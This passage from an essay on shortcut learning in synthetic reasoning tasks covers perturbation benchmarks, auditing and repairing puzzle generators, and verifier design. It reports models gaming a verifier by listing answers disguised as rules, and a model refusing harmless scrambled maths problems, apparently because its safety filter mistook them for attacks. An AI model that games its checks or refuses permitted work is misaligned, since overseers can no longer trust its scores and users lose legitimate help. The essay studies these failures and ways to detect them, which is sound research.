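Results for newer models vary widely. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) rewrites problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some rewrites replace words with stated substitutes. Others reverse the text or arrange its letters in a grid, and the prompt explains how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 53 percent for Nemotron-7B and 47 percent for Qwen3-30B, both open models.

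Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack. A refusal is not evidence of how a model would have solved the problem. Most of the losses among open models also came from scrambled letters and grids, while all the models did fairly well with substituted words. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how well models read unusual text than of whether they use mathematical shortcuts.

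Smaller changes can still cause errors. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists cases in which frontier models did worse on olympiad-style problems after changes such as renaming the variables, changing the setting or adding a distraction. These are selected examples, so they don't give a failure rate. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites earlier studies with large effects, including a fall in performance of more than 30 percent on deductive problems when the premises were reordered, and one of up to 51.55 percent in a study that changed the numbers.

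Most of these studies test finished models whose training data only the developer knows. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, also controlled the training. In their task, the model receives an output and the code of a function that transforms digit strings, and must find several inputs that produce that output. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 instances built from 18 functions and tested it on six other functions. It solved about 90 percent of ordinary instances.

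The model still scored above 80 percent when the task asked for three to six answers instead of two, but it scored 6 percent when the new functions produced outputs of a different length from their inputs. It worked backwards through the function on 85 percent of ordinary instances but on less than half of the harder variants, where it often listed possible strings until it ran out of room.

This differs from the BERT result because the model had learned a sound method and used it on the training task. Pang and Wang call the change a collapse of its reasoning strategy. The generator may also have contributed. Every training function returned an output the same length as its input, so the model could have learned to expect that. Counting how many of its wrong answers were the same length as the output would help test this.

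Adding a second kind of task to the training mix made the model more robust. These tasks made up half of the new mix, and each output had only one possible input, which made working backwards more certain. They were less like the test, which required several answers. Even so, the model used the better method almost twice as often on the altered tasks and scored much higher.

### Whether training on puzzles helps elsewhere

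Developers hope that training a model on generated puzzles will improve its reasoning in general. If the model learned only the quirks of the puzzle templates, it should do no better on other tasks.

Some studies find a clear benefit. Zeng and colleagues kept 50 of their 400 tasks out of training, and models did better on those 50 as the number of training tasks grew. They then used all 400 to train a small model that had stopped improving on its original data. The model gained an average of 3.37 percentage points across six mathematics, coding and logic benchmarks, compared with 0.49 points from continuing the original training with more than three times the computing power. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model improved on hard mathematics after extra training on logic puzzles alone.

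Reasoning Gym's results are more mixed. After training on algorithmic tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 23.8 to 52.9 percent in algebra and from 0.8 to 23.2 percent in geometry. Part of the gain could come from learning the expected answer format, which the training also rewarded. A model trained on algebra lost 2.3 points on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles. Two models trained on the library's mathematical tasks each gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, an outside benchmark, which is well within the margin of error. On MATH, a harder outside benchmark, one gained 9.7 points and the other 1.1.

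Other studies find little or no benefit. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), small models trained on stories about what characters believe gained 40 to 60 points on some of their training datasets but did not improve on other datasets of the same kind. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on a single set of logic puzzles often lowered coding scores, while combining two sets reduced the damage. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) trained models on picture puzzles such as jigsaws. Training on one type of puzzle made the models worse at the others, while training on a mixture made them better at every type.

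Variety in the training tasks seems to explain some of the disagreement. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) likewise concludes that training on one puzzle teaches methods specific to it, while training on several builds skills that carry over to other tasks. A habit that works for one template is less useful when the next task comes from another. But these studies also differ in their models, tasks and amount of training, so it is hard to say how much variety is enough.

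A model whose skills transfer may still use shortcuts, as the CoinRun agent did despite its skill on new terrain. It might learn useful algebra from a generator and also learn to count equations when the count is enough to get the answer.

### Where the comparison with game levels breaks down

In text tasks, as in game levels, held-out instances from the same generator don't reveal whether a model relies on the generator's regularities. But a language model starts training in a very different position from the CoinRun agent, which began with random weights and learned only from pixels and rewards.

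A language model learns what "descending" means before it sees any sorting tasks, so it may well follow that word even though the training never required it. Prior knowledge can also mislead. Xie and colleagues trained models on puzzles in which knights tell the truth, then changed the definition so that knights lie. Accuracy fell to almost zero. One of the models, Llama3-8B, solved about 80 percent of its training puzzles in their original form but not after the swap. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty. But knights were also honest throughout training, so the template could have taught the models that association. Training on invented role names and then swapping their definitions would help separate the two explanations.

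The prompt also describes the goal in words, which no CoinRun level does. This should rule out many proxies, but a model doesn't always do what the prompt asks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models generated puzzles about trains and asked for a general rule that explains which trains go east. Some answers just listed the eastbound trains. The ordinary verifier accepted these lists because they gave the right label for every train in the puzzle, but they failed when the team renamed the trains. GPT-5 nano gave such answers to 368 of 1,000 puzzles and the larger GPT-5 to four. The models not known to have had RLVR training gave none. Here the verifier accepted the wrong kind of answer, whereas in CoinRun the reward was correct and the levels were at fault.

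A language model's wrong answer is also harder to interpret than a CoinRun agent's run past the coin. A wrong answer to an altered problem could come from a shortcut, an arithmetic slip or a misread sentence. Written working can help, and Pang and Wang had another language model use it to sort the solutions by method. They could then distinguish a model that worked backwards from one that guessed, which the final answers alone often would not have allowed.

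## Testing and repairing a generator of text tasks

Auditing a generator of text tasks takes the same steps as auditing a game, but the first one is much cheaper. A short program can count the words, rules and names in thousands of puzzles without training a large model. A sensible order is:

1. Try to guess the answers from surface counts alone.
2. Change the names and the order of the sentences, and see whether a trained model's score falls.
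3. Generate the same kind of task by a second method and test the model on it.
4. Repair the generator.
5. Repeat the first three steps on the repaired version.

### Guessing from counts

An auditor can generate 10,000 puzzles and record a few numbers for each, such as its length, the number of rules and negations, and the position of the correct option. The auditor then trains a simple classifier on 8,000 of the puzzles to predict the answer from these numbers, and tests it on the other 2,000. The baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If true and false are equally common, chance rarely moves the test accuracy more than about 2 points from 50 percent, so 55 percent would be clear evidence of a leak.

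*PetriBench* (2026) reports a baseline of this kind for questions about Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. Linear models given only simple statistics of each net and question scored within about five points of a trivial baseline on all six tasks, and below it on two. But a linear model adds up the evidence from each feature separately, so it can miss combinations. Suppose a statement is true whenever the puzzle is long and has many negations, or is short and has few. Length and number of negations together give the answer, even though neither may predict it alone. A decision tree can find such a pattern because it splits on one feature and then another.

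Other shortcuts are easier to state as a rule than to find by counting. In one set of stories about objects in boxes, the model has to say what a box contains after a series of moves. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, found that in the basic version the last sentence that names an object always gives its location. A model can therefore answer every question without tracking the moves. In a harder version, which moves a box's contents without naming them, the last-mention rule is right 82 percent of the time after one operation and 54 percent after five or more.

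The auditor should also try withholding part of the task, as with the blind policies in games. *DSGym* (2026) ran data-science tasks without their data files and found that an agent could still answer some of them. One question was whether a variable called "smoke" is numerical or categorical, which can be guessed from the name. The equivalent test for a logic puzzle is to show only the statement, without the facts and rules.

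Finding a clue doesn't prove that a model uses it. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) audits multiple-choice questions in which the correct option comes from an existing text and a language model wrote the wrong ones. It uses classifiers to distinguish the correct options from the wrong ones by five measures that don't depend on meaning, such as the share of rare words. If the classifiers succeed, the options differ in style, but a model trained on the questions could still be choosing by content.

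An auditor can check by splitting the test puzzles according to whether the clue points to the right answer. Suppose it does in 70 percent of them, and a model scores 95 percent on those and 60 percent on the others. Its overall score of 84.5 percent hides the difference. The second group may be harder, so the auditor should also test a model that never trained on this generator.

### Changing names, order and method

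In the second step, a program replaces the names and invented words and shuffles the sentences and answer options, without changing the logic. If the trained model's score falls, either the model was relying on something the program changed, or the new version is harder for the model to process.

Renaming the terms in a task can greatly lower a model's accuracy. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with different words. Juran and colleagues checked that the two have the same plan lengths, unavoidable actions and number of solutions. Yet the reported accuracy of models that preceded OpenAI's o1 fell from as much as 62.6 percent to under 5 percent. The wording must account for the drop, but we can't tell from this whether the models had learned habits tied to the familiar words or were confused by the new ones. Training a second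 copy on the renamed puzzles would help, because if it learned them easily, we would know that the words themselves are not the obstacle.

Small effects need more careful testing. In another dataset, Juran and colleagues changed only the opening of some rules, from "Something that" to the clearer "Everything that". One model's accuracy rose from 59 to 66 percent, and another's from 58 to 63. But the answers to the unchanged prompts had shifted by about as much between an earlier run and the day of the test. The researchers therefore compared only answers collected on the same day, several per puzzle, and the effect was still borderline for each model.

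The third step changes how often each kind of puzzle appears, which is the test that BERT failed on SimpleLogic. The second method should change the counts that predicted the answer in the first step. It may also produce harder puzzles, so the auditor needs to train a model on them to show that they can be learned.

### What balancing costs

A designer can balance a feature by discarding puzzles, as in the SimpleLogic study, but must discard more of them when the feature predicts the answer better. Suppose half the puzzles are true and half are false, and a yes/no feature is present in 70 percent of the true ones and 30 percent of the false ones. Guessing "true" when the feature is present and "false" when it is absent is then right 70 percent of the time. Of every 100 puzzles with the feature, 70 are true and 30 are false, so the designer keeps all 30 false ones and 30 of the true ones.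 Of every 100 without it, the designer keeps all 30 true ones and 30 of the false ones, so 60 percent of all the puzzles remain.

The problem gets worse when several features each match the answer 70 percent of the time. The next table assumes that the features are independent given the answer, and that the guesser picks the answer that most of them indicate.

| Features | Score from guessing | Puzzles left after joint balancing |
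|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 43.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 32.6% |

With three features, the guesser is right if all three match or exactly two do, which gives 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Joint balancing keeps the rarer answers in every combination of features, which are the ones the guesser gets wrong, and an equal number of the others. If a is the guesser's accuracy, the share that survives is therefore

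2 × (1 − a).

Five yes/no features make 32 combinations, which is manageable. Five counts with ten possible values each make 100,000, and most of them would contain too few puzzles to balance. Balancing the features one at a time takes less work but leaves combinations of features, such as length and negations, unbalanced.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves misleading correlations, while too much removes meaningful information. This concern applies mainly to ordinary language, where a word can be a legitimate clue to what a sentence implies. In a logic puzzle meant to teach deduction, the designer loses little by making the number of rules useless as a clue.

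### Repairing puzzles in pairs

A designer can also build true and false puzzles as near-copies of each other, which avoids most of the waste. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, did this with the two samplers from the SimpleLogic study. Their program makes a provable statement unprovable by removing rules or facts until every proof fails, then adding others so that the puzzle still looks about as complex. It makes an unprovable statement provable by adding one rule that completes a proof and deleting another rule with the same conclusion.

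The table shows how strongly three features correlated with the answer, where 0 means no linear relation.

| Feature | Original puzzles | Altered copies | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the statement appears | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 |

The correlations nearly vanish in the combined set because they have opposite signs in the two halves and mostly cancel. If anything else distinguished altered copies from originals, a model could still use the number of rules as a clue by interpreting it oppositely in each half. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that their method leaves more complex clues, which a neural network might exploit. An auditor could look for such clues by training a classifier to tell originals from copies.

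They then trained small models on one sampler and tested them on the other. The effect of the repair depended on what else the models learned. When the models were also trained to write out the steps of each proof, adding the pairs raised the accuracy of their direct answers by 7.1 ± 3.0 points. Without that extra training, the change was −0.6 ± 7.8 points. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that depends entirely on shortcuts may have nothing to learn from once they are removed. So a repair can make training fail, and a low score afterward doesn't necessarily mean that the new puzzles are faulty.

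Vompa and Tammet also show that balancing one measure can leave a closely related one unbalanced. Earlier researchers had balanced unprovable puzzles by the depth of a search backwards from the statement. Most of those puzzles were still shallow when measured forwards from the facts, so depth was still a clue to the answer. Vompa and Tammet balanced the forward measure instead.

### Retesting after the repair

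Repairing a generator can introduce a new clue, and Juran and colleagues nearly published a result caused by one. Many generators set a puzzle's difficulty by writing a proof of the desired length and giving the solver its premises, but the puzzle may have other proofs. In the FLD×2 dataset, problems labelled as five steps deep have on average only about two steps that every proof must include.

To test whether problems with unavoidable steps are better for training, Juran and colleagues compared two sets with the same stated depth. Proofs could avoid most of the steps in the first set and almost none in the second. The second set appeared to train a better model, by 11 points on one outside test. But choosing problems with unavoidable steps had also changed how often their conclusions contained a negation. Negation separated false statements from true ones by 0.34 in the second set and 0.13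 in the first. After they balanced negation in both sets and trained 14 models on each, no test showed a clear difference.

The classifier from the first step would have detected this clue if negation was among its features. After a repair, the auditor should therefore rerun the classifier with features that the designer did not use for balancing. The auditor should also test a new model trained on the repaired puzzles, because the old model still uses the shortcuts it learned from the original ones.

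Building problems to specification can again take less computation than filtering them. Juran and colleagues found that only 5 percent of ordinarily generated problems with 30-step proofs in simple propositional logic needed all 30 steps. Their program works backwards from the conclusion, avoids combinations of steps known to have a shortcut, and checks each finished problem. It succeeded on at least 99 percent of requests.

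### Controls in a recent puzzle generator

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* describes a generator with several of these protections. Each puzzle offers four statements, only one of which follows from the facts. The generator writes a proof for each statement, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one premise.

| Control | Clue it is meant to remove |
|---|---|
| Random five-letter words for properties, and names reassigned in every puzzle | The meaning of a word, or a name that tends to go with the answer |
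| Broken premise chosen at random from the whole proof | A break that is always in the same place |
| Random insertion of "not" | The number of negations |
| Facts and answer options in random order | The position of the answer |

Shuffling removes position as a clue, and fresh words remove any stable link between a word and the answer. The other two controls are harder to judge from the design alone. The published tests include neither an attempt to guess answers from surface counts nor a comparison with a version that lacks one of the controls. A theorem prover confirmed that the labels were correct in 1,000 puzzles from every configuration, but this check does not show whether the labels are easy to guess.

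The generator's published procedure is detailed enough to calculate how well one such guess would score. In the simplest version, a proof of depth D consists of one fact and a chain of D rules, and the program breaks it by deleting one of the D + 1 premises at random. If it deletes the last rule, the statement to be proved no longer appears anywhere in the facts, so a guesser can rule it out without reasoning. Ignoring the few distracting rules that the program adds, choosing at random among the statements that do appear would score 47 percent at depth 1 and 27 percent at depth 12, against 25 percent for blind guessing. The clue is therefore too weak to explain the 90 percent accuracy that the trained models reached on deep puzzles. Never deleting the last rule would remove the clue, but then no proof would be broken at its final step.

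There is also indirect evidence that the training taught some real deduction. A program checked the written reasoning behind 1,768 correct answers and found that earlier steps supported the final answer in 89.4 percent of cases. The same model's average on eight outside benchmarks rose from 49.4 to 55.7 percent. A copy trained to imitate correct proofs scored higher on new puzzles from the generator, at 97.3 percent. But its average on those benchmarks fell to 24.1 percent, so a held-out score can be a poor measure of what the training was worth.

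### When the checker is at fault

Repairing the generator does not help if the verifier rewards the wrong kind of answer. In the train puzzles, some models listed the eastbound trains instead of stating a rule, and the verifier accepted the lists. Helff and colleagues detect this with *isomorphic perturbation testing*. The model answers once, and the verifier checks that answer on the original puzzle and on a copy in which every train and car has a new name but the same colours and other properties. A general rule passes both checks, while a list of names passes only the first.

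Some of the lists were disguised as rules. One such rule required the train to contain one of several individually named cars. A person skimming the answers could mistake it for a real solution, but checking it against the renamed copy exposes it automatically.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini gave no such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort (the breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83). The share of puzzles it solved with a valid rule also rose, from about 55 to 68 and then 80 percent, a much larger change than the increase in shortcuts. Helff and colleagues suggest that extra computation may go into exploiting the verifier instead of reasoning better, but their figures show that it did both. Most of the shortcuts were on the hardest puzzles, which fits their other suggestion, that a model falls back on a list when it can't find the rule.

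They also tested whether the verifier causes the behaviour by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the verifier that renames the objects. With the ordinary verifier, the model's score began to diverge after about 250 steps from the score its answers would have earned after renaming, and by the end it was about 3.5 points higher, out of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the verifier mattered, although it comes from one run of each kind.

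Renaming the objects repairs the checker, but it would not remove a regularity in the generator. If the correct rule always concerned the colour of a car, a model that never considered length or cargo would still find every rule. Its answers would also hold after renaming, because renaming does not change the colours. The designer would have to generate puzzles with other kinds of rule to expose this shortcut.

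Helff and colleagues acknowledge that all these results come from one benchmark about trains. Renaming also can't expose a shortcut when the answer is a number. The link to RLVR is less consistent than they suggest, since two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR gave no shortcuts, while a later version with more RLVR training gave 13.

### Having models write or combine the tasks

If an agent learns a bad habit from one template, a designer can hope that training on hundreds of different tasks will cancel it out. Language models can now write those tasks. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 topics, such as graph colouring and scheduling, and had it write programs that generate problems and check the answers. Claude then reviewed the programs for loopholes, and a filter removed tasks whose difficulty setting had no effect, leaving 418 tasks.

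To test whether variety helped, He and colleagues varied the number of tasks while keeping the total number of training problems at about 16,000. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 percent on a broad reasoning benchmark before training, 71.2 after training on 25 tasks, 69.9 on 100 and 75.2 on 400. The largest set did best, but scores did not rise steadily with the number of tasks.

On a harder benchmark, the model scored 11.2 percent before training and 14.3 percent after. Always giving the most common answer to each kind of question scored 13.1 percent, so part of the gain could come from better guessing. However, the trained model beat this constant answer on seven of the 23 kinds of question, compared with three for the untrained model.

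These experiments don't test whether the tasks share clues. He and colleagues measured variety by having a model describe the reasoning each task requires and grouping similar descriptions. Two tasks about different subjects could have the same fault, such as a correct answer that is usually the largest number in the question. One model wrote and reviewed every program, so its programming habits could affect the whole collection. A reviewer that reads a few sample questions is also unlikely to notice a pattern that appears only across thousands.

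Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, make existing tasks more useful for training by combining them. Their program, RACES, can feed the output of one task into the next and require the model to give every intermediate result. It can also hide the order of the steps and require the model to recover it. A small model trained on combinations of 50 tasks averaged 50.8 on outside benchmarks, compared with 50.4 when trained on 300 tasks separately and 51.9 when trained on combinations of all 300. The models trained on separate tasks earned more reward during training, so training reward was a poor guide to which method would transfer better.

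Combining tasks can break some regularities, because a task that normally draws its own input instead receives the previous task's output, which may be longer, larger or in a different order. Combining tasks can also create new regularities. If a sorting task comes before one that asks for the smallest number in the list, the answer is always the first number. Each task keeps its original wording, and the first task in a chain keeps its original inputs. Xiang and colleagues compare benchmark scores, which do not measure how many old regularities survive or how many new ones appear.

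Some evidence suggests that synthetic tasks can look more varied or demanding than they are. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) examines six synthetic task sets for command-line agents. On its measure of depth, 94 percent of the 296 solved tasks scored 3 or less. They involved more work than tasks curated by people, with a median of 68 lines against 17, but the share with a depth of 5 or more was no higher. The figures cover only solved tasks, so they may leave out some of the deepest.

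A new source of tasks can also teach a habit that is wrong elsewhere. Juran and colleagues added logic problems that list every fact about a small imaginary world, so anything not listed is false. Models trained on them began to treat ordinary texts the same way, and answered "false" where the text left the question open. Juran and colleagues corrected this, while keeping the other benefits, by hiding some of the facts and labelling the affected questions as undecided. But in every mixture they tried, the models still answered that the conclusion followed when a premise that the proof needed had been removed.

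For a large collection of tasks, an auditor can extend the guessing test by training the classifier on surface counts from 300 tasks and having it predict the answers to 100 others. If it is more accurate than always guessing the most common answer in those 100, the tasks share a clue, and adding more tasks from the same source will probably reinforce that clue.
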